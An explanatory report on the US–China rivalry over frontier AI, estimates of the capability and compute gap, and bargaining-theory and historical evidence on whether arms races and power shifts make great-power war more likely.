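# Great-power rivalry over frontier AI and the risk of war between states

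## Who is competing over frontier AI, and what would count as direct conflict?

The United States and China are competing to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Both are great powers, states with the military and economic means to challenge any other state, and both have nuclear weapons. Their forces last fought each other in the Korean War of 1950–53. The two governments disagree about Taiwan, trade, military influence in Asia and, more recently, AI.

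Scholars differ on whether AI makes war between states more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists war as one of three dangers of a race, along with defeat by a rival and loss of control over the technology. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes conflicting views. The political scientist James Fearon expects nuclear weapons to keep deterring great powers from invading each other, but Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, warns that a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may think it must strike first.

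### The competitors

In the United States, private companies build frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have produced most of the strongest models (a model is the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT), and Meta and SpaceXAI also field frontier systems. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides China's developers into large technology firms, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Most Chinese developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of their best models so that anyone can download and run them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese developers who take turns at the top. Neither government builds frontier models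 itself, though both have ways to steer the companies that do.

Every other country is far behind the United States and China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, but several matter for other reasons. Taiwan's plants make a large share of the world's advanced chips. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply machines, materials and memory that chipmakers cannot easily replace. Japan and South Korea also host American bases, and the Philippines gives American forces access to some of its own bases, so a war in the western Pacific could easily reach their territory. Russia has no developer near the frontier, but its nuclear arsenal is roughly the same size as America's, and neither Washington nor Beijing could plan a major war without taking it into account.

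### How far apart the two leaders are

Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by how many months ago an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

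The figure probably understates the American lead somewhat, because Epoch dates models by public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. It adds two months to the American lead to account for this, though that number is one writer's estimate.

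Measures from 2026 show a smaller gap on some tests and a larger one on others. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index.

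Estimates of how far Chinese models lag depend heavily on whether developers could have seen the test questions beforehand. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He suspects that Chinese developers tailor their models to the tests, perhaps without meaning to. Inc. Russia reports that the US standards institute NIST also estimated a lag of about eight months when it examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April.

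Percentages are harder to interpret than months. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, found that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind the best American one on a collection of tests called LiveBench, scoring 81.1 to the American model's 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Stanford's AI Index found that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to MeriTalk, which seems to contradict Epoch. The likely reason, given in Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), is that Stanford's comparison uses a ranking in which people vote for the answer they prefer, which may not come from the more capable system.

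Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls. All this evidence suggests a gap of six to nine months, with the private tests pointing to the upper end.

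China's position in frontier AI depends partly on American work. Chinese developers use distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones, to gain capabilities that American companies spent heavily to develop. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that America's advantage in computing power would by itself give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. ChinaTalk thinks distillation helps China slightly more than that. If American companies block distillation, the gap could widen even if Chinese talent and effort stay the same.

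The gap in computing power, or compute, is much wider. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, including chips that China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. The Institute for Progress gives a ratio of sixteen to one for the leading companies on each side, which 80,000 Hours mistakenly applies to the two countries as a whole. Estimates of this kind also depend on guesses about smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chip counts also leave out electricity, which JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* lists as a growing Chinese advantage.

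The United States leads China in AI spending as well as compute. Heffernan reports a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related investment, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. Heffernan also puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The private investment figures omit Chinese government funds, which may be large, and neither comparison adjusts for what a dollar buys in each country. None of these measures, in months, chips or money, covers the information most important to a general, which is what either country's armed forces can do with AI.

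### What "the AI race" refers to

Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which doesn't specify what there is to win. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) distinguishes five contests, following earlier work by his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. Countries compete to build the most advanced system, to use AI in armed forces and intelligence services, to adopt it across the economy, and to dominate the worldwide market for AI products. In the fifth contest, which everyone should want to avoid, competitors cut back on safety until a disaster follows. Countries also compete over the supply of chips, where Washington restricts exports to China, and over whose technical standards and laws other countries adopt.

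A country can lead in one contest and trail in another. American companies build the strongest models, but Chinese models are cheap and widely used. Chinese firms built seven of the ten models that handled the most text in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers. That count comes from Mozilla, a non-profit that campaigns for open models, and is cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026).

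These contests also carry different risks of war. Several countries can benefit economically from adopting AI, even if one is ahead. The contest to build the most advanced system looks more dangerous because some people expect it to have a single, permanent winner. That expectation rests on three ideas.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ in how capable it must be. Rendall and colleagues require performance at the level of the most competent humans, whereas Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, require human-level or superhuman cognition "across a wide variety of tasks". Two governments using different definitions could disagree about whether a rival's system was AGI.

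Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that is far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Those who think it could follow soon after AGI usually argue that AI systems would do AI research, producing better systems that would do the research even faster. They call this process an intelligence explosion.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. If superintelligence gave a state this advantage, a lead of seven months might matter enormously; otherwise, coming second would be harmful but bearable. Rendall and colleagues believe that the possibility of such an advantage could alone set off an intense arms race, though they judge that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first.

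The proposed mechanism is the security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe, so both arm. Suppose the United States builds huge data centres because it fears falling behind. Chinese officials cannot be sure how Washington will use them, so they expand their own programme, and American officials take the expansion as proof that they were right to worry. This can happen even if neither side wants a fight. AI may make the problem worse than tanks or missiles did because, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, its civilian and military forms are often functionally identical. That would make it hard for a government to show that its intentions were peaceful.

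### From espionage to nuclear war

Most forms of hostility between the two countries are not war. Direct conflict means that one state's military uses armed force against another's, which excludes trade restrictions, spying and arming a third party's troops. The table lists the main steps in order of severity and shows how scholars would record each in the Correlates of War data, the standard historical record of fighting between states.

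| Step | Example | Direct conflict? | Correlates of War category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Agents steal a model's weights | No | None |
| Cyber sabotage | Malware corrupts a training run | No, unless the damage resembles that of an armed attack | Usually none |
| Limited strike | Missiles hit a data centre | Yes | Militarised dispute |
| Regional war | Fleets and air forces fight over Taiwan | Yes | Interstate war, once deaths pass the threshold |
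| Nuclear war | One or both sides use nuclear weapons | Yes | Interstate war |

Some activity near the bottom of the table is already happening. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation, according to The Korea Times. Anthropic reported the same month that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to the Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. It is debatable whether this counts as espionage, since the firms obtained the messages by using the product.

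Direct conflict begins with a limited strike, but the line between that and lesser attacks is blurred. Malware that wrecked a power station and killed its staff would do the same kind of damage as a bomb, and several governments have said they might respond to such an attack with force. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, observes that a large military strike would be obvious, whereas a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination might stay secret. A government could therefore suffer serious harm without knowing whom to blame, or blame the wrong state.

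The two categories in the last column appear throughout the research on why states fight. An interstate war is fighting between states with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A militarised dispute is an episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, whether or not war follows. A naval exercise staged as a warning can qualify even if nobody fires a shot. Chinese and Soviet troops killed each other on their shared border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons, but the episode counts as a dispute rather than a war because fewer than 1,000 died in battle. Looking only at interstate war would miss such cases, which may be the ones that come closest to catastrophe between nuclear powers.

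Most statistical studies use the dyad, a pair of states, as their unit and record whether a dispute or war began between the two in each year. The United States and China form one dyad, which researchers call mixed because one state is a democracy and the other is not. A war over Taiwan that drew in Japan would involve a second dyad, Japan and China.

### What it means to make war more likely

The claim that AI makes war more likely compares the current rivalry, in which both countries are competing over frontier AI, with the same rivalry without that competition. The dispute over Taiwan and both nuclear arsenals would exist in either case. AI raises the risk only if war is more probable with the competition than without it. A war over Taiwan in 2030 would not settle the question, since it might have happened anyway.

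A long peace would not show whether frontier AI affects the risk of war. If, for illustration, the chance of war each year were 1% without frontier AI and 1.5% with it, AI would have raised the yearly risk by half, which is a very large effect. Over ten years, the chance of war would be about 10% without AI and 14% with it, so peace would still be far more likely than war in both cases. Nobody could detect that difference from a single decade of history, so the argument has to rely on mechanisms and on evidence from comparable rivalries. The effect may also depend on the kind of conflict. AI might make sabotage more common and nuclear war rarer, or the reverse.

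AI could affect the risk of war by changing military power, leaders' beliefs, the stakes or the speed of decisions. It would change military power if it altered what armed forces can do, for example by helping one side find the other's missile submarines. Beliefs can matter even if the balance of power has not changed, because leaders act on what they expect. AI capabilities are much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, so two governments might each enter a war confident of winning. The stakes rise if leaders come to think that second place means permanent subjection, since they may then take risks they would never take over tariffs. Automation can also speed up decisions in a crisis, leaving officials less time to check a warning or call the other side.

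Any of these effects could also favour peace. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI might help to monitor arms control agreements and correct the misjudgements that have led states into war. The same tool may even aid both peace and war. Software that finds hidden missile launchers in satellite images would let inspectors verify a treaty, but it would also give a commander planning a first strike a list of targets.

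## Why do states fight when a deal would cost both of them less?

War kills people and destroys wealth, and leaders usually know this before they start one. Both sides would have done better to agree at the outset to whatever settlement ends the fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they don't, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, revised his answer. Both treat a dispute as a negotiation that either side can abandon to fight.

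### Why a deal always exists

Fearon imagines two states with $100 to divide. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each state, half of $100 minus the $20 cost. Neither will accept less than $30, but any split that gives each state between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting. This range of deals exists because war would waste $40, and the range widens as war gets costlier.

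Such a deal exists even if one state is stronger. If one had an 80% chance of winning, war would be worth $60 to it and nothing to its rival, and both would prefer any deal that gave the stronger state between $60 and $100. The balance of power affects who gets more, but it doesn't explain why they fight. If AI made the United States much stronger and everyone knew it, China would have to settle for less, but both would still prefer some deal to war.

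### Secrets and bluffs

Now suppose each state is certain it would win. War is then worth $80 to each, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both. Fearon points out that ignorance alone can't explain this, because the two governments could compare what they know and correct their mistakes. But each can gain by bluffing or keeping secrets. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin.

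Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces, and it knew how far its own army had improved. But it had no good way to share what it knew. Russia would not have believed boasts about Japanese troops, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

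Uncertainty can lead even a careful government to risk war. Suppose one state makes a single final offer in the $100 game without knowing whether war would cost its rival $5 or $40. The rival would accept $45 in either case, leaving the state $55. If the state offers only $10, it keeps $90 if war would cost the rival $40, but otherwise the rival fights and the state can expect only $30. If the two cases are equally likely, the lower offer yields $60 on average, so a rational state would make it and accept an even chance of war.

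AI makes this problem worse because a state may lose a capability by demonstrating it. If the United States had used AI to find a way into China's air-defence network, it could prove this only by revealing the flaw, which Chinese engineers would then repair. Without proof, China would have good reason to suspect a bluff. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI, and also includes the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities among the likely causes.

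### When power is about to shift

States can fail to agree even when they have no secrets, because a state may be unable to promise believably that it will not exploit greater strength later. This is called a commitment problem, and it matters most when one state is about to become much stronger.

In a simple model, a rising state and a declining state divide a prize every year. As in Fearon's model, the rising state makes the offers, and the declining state accepts or fights. War destroys a share d of the prize for good, as in Powell's, and the winner keeps the rest for ever. The declining state would win a war with probability p1 this year and p2 in any later year, so power shifts only once. Both states discount the future by a factor k, so if k is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

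If the prize is worth 1 a year, owning all of it forever is worth 1/(1 − k) today. If the declining state fights now, it has a probability p1 of owning what the war leaves, so fighting is worth p1(1 − d)/(1 − k) to it.

To work out what peace is worth, start with next year. The rising state will by then be stronger, and it will offer only what the declining state could expect from a war, p2(1 − d) a year. It can promise more today, but it will have no reason to keep the promise. This year is its only chance to be generous, and the most it can hand over is the whole prize, worth 1. The best possible peace is therefore worth 1 + k·p2(1 − d)/(1 − k). The declining state fights if war is worth more than that, which simplifies to:

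(1 − d)(p1 − k·p2) > 1 − k

If power will not shift, p2 equals p1 and the condition never holds, however small the losses from war. The table shows what happens when power does shift. For illustration, it assumes that the prize is worth 100 a year, k is 0.9 and p1 is 0.6.

| Later chance of winning (p2) | Share destroyed (d) | Value of fighting now | Value of the best peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
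| 0.5 | 0.1 | 540 | 505 | War |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 300 | 325 | Peace |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 300 | 122.5 | War |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 30 | 102.25 | Peace |

In the first row, the left side of the condition is 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.45) = 0.135, which is more than 0.1, so the declining state attacks. Both states would do better if the rising state paid 57 a year forever. The declining state would have 570 instead of the 540 it can expect from war, and the rising state would keep 430 instead of 360. But both governments know that from next year the rising state could cut the payment to 45 without provoking an attack.

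A small shift in power leads to war only if fighting would destroy fairly little of the prize the two states want, but a collapse in one state's power can lead to war even if fighting would destroy half of it. With p2 at 0.05, the declining state attacks unless war would destroy at least 82% of the prize. Nuclear weapons may keep war that destructive, as in the last row, if each side can still retaliate.

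The result also depends on who makes the offers. In Powell's model the declining state makes them, so it can keep more of what war would have destroyed. With the same numbers and p2 at 0.05, it fights only if war would destroy less than about 31% of the prize. The harsher version, in which the rising state makes the offers, seems closer to what people fear from AI, since a state with overwhelming AI could probably dictate terms.

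Fearon stresses that the declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect its rival to attack. He also cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who judged that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, meant to stop a rival growing stronger. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the same motive could tempt states to attack over AGI.

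Frontier AI could create this commitment problem if it quickly gave one state a large and permanent advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why American promises of good behaviour might not reassure a rival that expected the United States to gain such an advantage. A penalty that looks heavy today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. American intentions could also change, because new leaders take office and existing ones may want more as they gain power. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* also puts commitment problems ahead of secrecy as a reason for war before one state develops superintelligence.

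A temporary lead is less dangerous than a permanent one. Suppose the declining state in the third row expected to recover its full strength after one bad year. Even if it got nothing in that year, peace would be worth 343 to it and war only 300. The six to nine months by which Chinese models trail American ones should therefore worry Beijing much less than a lead it could never close. A temporary lead carries a different risk if the losses from war would be small, because the leading state may want to use its advantage before it fades.

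Powell finds the same mechanism in other situations. If striking first brings a big advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. If two states are bargaining over a source of power, such as the Golan Heights before the Six-Day War of 1967, each concession leaves the state that makes it weaker in the next round of talks. Advanced chips are also a source of power, so a government that gave some up in a deal would have less to bargain with afterwards.

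### Prizes that nobody can divide

Some disputes seem to leave no room for compromise. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and a throne can't be divided. Fearon accepts that such disputes could cause war in theory, but he doubts they explain much, since governments can usually offer money or a concession on something else.

Powell argues that an indivisible prize is another commitment problem. Two states could draw lots for the prize at the same odds as war and avoid the losses of fighting. In the $100 game, tossing a coin for the whole sum would be worth $50 to each side, compared with $30 for war. But whoever lost the toss might refuse to accept the result and fight anyway.

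Superintelligence looks like an indivisible prize to anyone who expects it to bring a decisive strategic advantage. The United States and China could in principle draw lots for the right to build it, but the loser would have to stop its own work and trust a winner that nobody could resist. They could also build it together, but a joint project would last only as long as neither partner could take it over. Most of what the two countries compete for is easier to share, including export markets and the gains from using AI at home. The danger of war therefore depends heavily on whether leaders believe President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins, even if the claim is false.

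### Is speed the danger or the cure?

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, in separate chapters of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, draw opposite conclusions about how fast AI should develop.

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the run-up to AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or how they would react to pressure. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet leaders stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, so this period could be long. She would rather move through it quickly, with governments open enough to follow one another's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use.

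Brundage thinks the danger is the speed of AI progress. He predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners, for example by giving outsiders only days or weeks to test a new model. American and Soviet officials had years to develop deterrence and ways of talking to each other, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

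The bargaining model supports Brundage on rapid shifts in power. If the declining state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.6 to 0.05 in one year, that state fights even if war would destroy half the prize. If the same fall takes 11 years, at five percentage points a year, the state never fights, even if war would destroy only a tenth of the prize, because the rising state can make up for each year's small loss with a concession that year.

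But fast technical progress does not necessarily shift power quickly. If American and Chinese systems improved at the same pace, each country's chance of winning a war could stay about the same, and a shorter period of confusion would leave less time for mistakes. Kreps's case for speed is therefore strongest if the two countries stay close, and much weaker if a small lead lets one side's AI improve itself and pull further ahead.

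Openness can prevent a war that would have started because both sides expected to win, but Powell shows that learning more about a rival can also make war more likely. In 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as Hitler's aims became clearer. In the table's third row, suppose the declining state is unsure whether its power will collapse or stay the same. It keeps the peace as long as it puts the chance of a collapse below about 28%, but proof that the collapse was coming would lead it to attack. Patell and Guest make the related point that the United States would find it easier to reassure rivals who doubt that a decisive advantage is possible.

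Openness may also resolve less uncertainty than Kreps hopes. Analysts can all test the same public Chinese models, yet their estimates of how far behind those models are still differ by several months. Kreps also admits that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by sharing information while its rival kept secrets. On balance, the bargaining model supports openness when the truth is reassuring, but it gives little reason to pursue speed for its own sake.

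### How AI could make deals easier

AI might also help states reach agreements. Kreps suggests that rivals could use advanced systems to simulate a crisis and see how the other side might interpret a blockade or a troop movement. Better monitoring of arms control would make cheating harder to hide. Neither would be enough if the rising state could break its promises openly and get away with it.

The ability to make binding promises would be a bigger change. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that people cannot. If the rising state in the first row could guarantee its 57 a year, neither side would have a reason to fight. No government has such a tool. Rendall and colleagues also note that binding commitments could be used to coerce as well as to cooperate.

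AI might also make leaders more cautious. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests that a commander who fears that an enemy has secretly broken into his systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation. If both sides worry about this equally, war could become slightly less likely.

Economic growth is less certain to help. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that AI will bring enough wealth to ease conflicts over scarce resources. In the model, though, a growing prize makes controlling the future worth more compared with this year's concession. If the prize grew by about 5.6% a year, the table's second row would change from peace to war. The model assumes that twice the wealth is worth twice as much, so it may overstate this effect for governments that are already rich.

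### Leaders who misjudge or profit from war

The main objection to this approach is that leaders are often neither well informed nor devoted to the national interest. *The puzzle of war*, an online explainer, lists irrational leaders and irrational systems of government as causes of war, alongside secrecy and commitment problems. Fearon deliberately leaves such causes out and treats each state as a single rational actor. He acknowledges, though, that leaders can enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the costs, and that this matters a great deal in practice.

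The model can account for some of this, because leaders act on the numbers they believe. If officials in Beijing wrongly expected American AI to reduce their chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.05, they would be as tempted to attack as if it were true. A leader who expected to escape most of the destruction might act as though war cost a tenth of the prize when it actually cost half, which would move the case from the second row of the table to the first.

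Powell also shows how a ruling group's own interests can cause a war that a united country would avoid. The group may fight if victory would improve its chances of staying in power, even though peace would leave the country wealthier. Its domestic opponents could prevent the war if they could credibly promise it a generous share after it lost office, but it has no reason to trust them. The temptation to fight grows when victory is likely and war would do little damage, so an AI advantage that seemed to make victory easy could also increase the risk of war for these domestic reasons.

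This reply weakens the model, because if any mistake or private motive can change the numbers, almost any war will fit it after the event. Erik Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. The model is more useful for judging which changes raise the risk of war. A sudden and permanent shift in power raises it most, especially if leaders expect to lose little by fighting.

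## What do past arms races and long periods without great-power war show?

Researchers use the historical record to study how often arms races and shifts in power have led to war. An arms race here means that two states rapidly build up their forces at the same time, each in response to the other. Some researchers count the disputes and rivalries that ended in war, and compare those that followed an arms race with those that didn't. Others study the decades in which great powers didn't fight each other, and ask what kept the peace and whether it was partly luck.

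### Disputes that followed arms races

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace looked at 99 disputes between major powers. To identify arms races, he estimated how fast each side's military strength had been growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates, giving a score that would be high only if both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with three of the other 71.

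Other scholars soon challenged these figures. Miller (2025), who reproduces the main tables from the debate, treats Paul Diehl's 1983 reply as typical. Wallace never published his measure of arms races, and Diehl could not reproduce it. It might also have given a high score when only one state was arming. Most seriously, Wallace treated each pair of enemies in the world wars as a separate case. A single war with three countries on each side would then count as nine wars, and as nine confirmations of the theory if those countries had been arming beforehand. Diehl recoded the major-power disputes of 1816 to 1970 and found a much weaker pattern.

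| Study | Disputes that led to war after an arms race | Disputes that led to war without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample (1997) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller (2025) | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

With so few cases, a difference as large as Diehl's would occur by chance about three times in ten. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) combined different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. Arms races were associated with escalation to war in every combination, and dropping the controversial pairs from the world wars made little difference. The table shows one of her tests, which uses Diehl's measure. A gap as large as the one in that test would occur by chance about three times in 10,000.

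Miller's test uses newer data on confrontations between strategic rivals, states that see each other as threatening competitors. He counts a case as an arms race only if both sides had begun arming before the confrontation and were still arming at the time. He warns that he is still revising this measure, but his result is close to Sample's.

Disputes that follow an arms race have been roughly three times as likely to end in war as other disputes, but about three-quarters of them ended without war. No arms race preceded 17 of the 31 wars in Sample's table or 180 of the 200 in Miller's, so war doesn't require one. The percentages refer to single disputes, and two rivals may have several during one arms race. If three disputes each carried an independent 26% risk of war, the chance of at least one war would be about 60%.

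Counting disputes would also miss any arms race that made two states so afraid of each other that they avoided confrontation. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) dealt with this by identifying arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals in arms races had more disputes and more wars than other rivals.

### Does arming cause war or only accompany it?

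States usually race because they already expect trouble, so hostility could cause both the arms race and the war. Suppose bitter rivals have 100 disputes, 30% of which lead to war, and milder rivals have 200, 5% of which lead to war, whether or not the rivals have been arming. Bitter rivals race more often, so 60 of their disputes follow an arms race, compared with 20 of the milder rivals' disputes. War would then follow about 24% of the disputes with an arms race and about 10% of those without one, even though arming had no effect.

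Of the 80 disputes that follow an arms race, 19 (24%) end in war, compared with 21 (10%) of the other 220. These figures are similar to Sample's, even though arming has no effect in the example.

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked researchers to stop repeating the same test and work out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues tried to do this with a statistical model that separates how rivals enter a dispute from how a dispute becomes a war, and found that arms races were still associated with both. This is the best evidence that arming itself does some harm, though such a model can adjust only for the kinds of hostility that researchers have measured. Nioutsikos, who studies Greece and Turkey, thinks research on such pairs has stalled because it is so hard to observe motives, which distinguish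 a real arms race from two build-ups that happen to coincide.

Miller belongs to a school that sees arms races as one of several steps towards war. On this view, a quarrel, usually over territory, leads governments to arm. Arming deepens mistrust and strengthens politicians who favour confrontation, which makes the next quarrel harder to settle. Hostility and arms would then reinforce each other, and there would be no simple answer to which of them caused the war.

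An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues instead that arms races do not cause war, and that every war that followed a build-up resulted from the weakness of the state that was attacked. This is hard to test because an attacker nearly always expects to win, so its victim can always be called weak afterwards. The article also advises states to keep arming without considering how their rivals will respond. But it is right that racing and failing to race carry different dangers. In the bargaining model, a state that lets its rival pull far ahead may create the kind of shift in power that leads to war.

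Studies of military budgets are less alarming than studies of arms races. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) combined spending records with data on armed conflicts over 75 years. Higher joint spending by a pair of countries had no statistically significant effect on direct conflict between them. An effect appeared only when they included indirect conflict, such as supporting the other country's enemies. By this broader measure, an 11% rise in the pair's total spending went with a 5.3% fall in the probability of conflict ten years later. The fall is proportional, so a 1% risk would become about 0.95%.

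The paper's data on pairs of countries contain only 61 conflicts, and it has not been peer reviewed. If a country spends more because it expects an attack, spending will also look more dangerous than it is. In the analysis of individual countries, a 12% rise in spending was associated with a 3.6% fall in the long-run risk of conflict for democracies and a 0.84% rise for autocracies. The paper offers a possible explanation, which is that autocracies more often arm in order to attack. American and Chinese build-ups might therefore have different effects, but most of the conflicts behind those two figures were civil wars.

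Leaders may also choose an arms race for what it brings them, whereas all these studies treat a race as something that happens to governments. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that the great powers before 1914 used their armament programmes to intimidate and outmanoeuvre their rivals, and saw the race partly as an opportunity. Wilhelmine Germany, for example, hoped that a large fleet would make Britain more accommodating. If a government is racing for leverage, reassuring it that nobody plans to attack will not be enough to make it stop.

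### When a rising state catches up

Arms races matter in the bargaining model because they can change who would win a war. Economic growth can do the same more slowly. Power transition theory, first proposed by the political scientist A. F. K. Organski in 1958, holds that war between great powers is most likely when a rising state that dislikes the existing international order becomes about as powerful as the state that dominates it. This conflicts with the older idea that an even balance of power keeps the peace.

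Graham Allison of Harvard made a simpler version famous as the Thucydides Trap. The name comes from the Greek historian's remark that the rise of Athens, and the fear this caused in Sparta, made war inevitable. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015) lists 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, and the four exceptions are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States around 1900, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Britain and France facing a reunited Germany since 1990.

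In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania (2021) notes that a naive reader of this list would put the chance of war between the United States and China at about 75%. Even if the 16 cases were a fair sample, there are so few that the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 93%. Allison does not claim to have found a law, and Hanania points out that Allison concedes in his book that the data set is too small for one.

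The fairness of the sample is doubtful. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* says that Allison's team drew its cases from leading histories and tried to include every one that fitted, but acknowledges that scholars have no agreed measure of national power, so the team had to judge which states were rising and which were ruling. Steve Chan, a political scientist, argues in RSIS's *Thucydides' Trap* (2019) that these judgements were inconsistent. The list includes Sweden's challenge to the Habsburgs but omits Prussia's challenge to Austria, which led to war in 1866. It counts Britain and France as ruling powers that Germany overtook peacefully, but leaves out China's peaceful overtaking of Britain, France, Russia and Japan, and Japan's earlier overtaking of Britain, France and the Soviet Union.

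Adding those seven peaceful cases and the war of 1866 would give 13 wars in 24 cases, or 54%. Even if one disputes Chan's list, a few reasonable changes can move the result by 20 percentage points. The count also has no comparison group. Judging whether power transitions are dangerous requires knowing how often great powers fought when neither was overtaking the other. Chan points out that China fought the United States in Korea long before anyone thought China might overtake America.

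Other features of the same cases may matter as much. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap* sorts them by whether alliances were involved. Nine of the ten with alliances ended in war, compared with three of the six without. These numbers are just as small and depend on the same choice of cases, so they cannot prove that alliances are the cause, but they show that a second explanation easily fits the list. Nuclear weapons are a third possible explanation, since the only two cases since 1945 both ended peacefully, while 12 of the 14 earlier ones ended in war.

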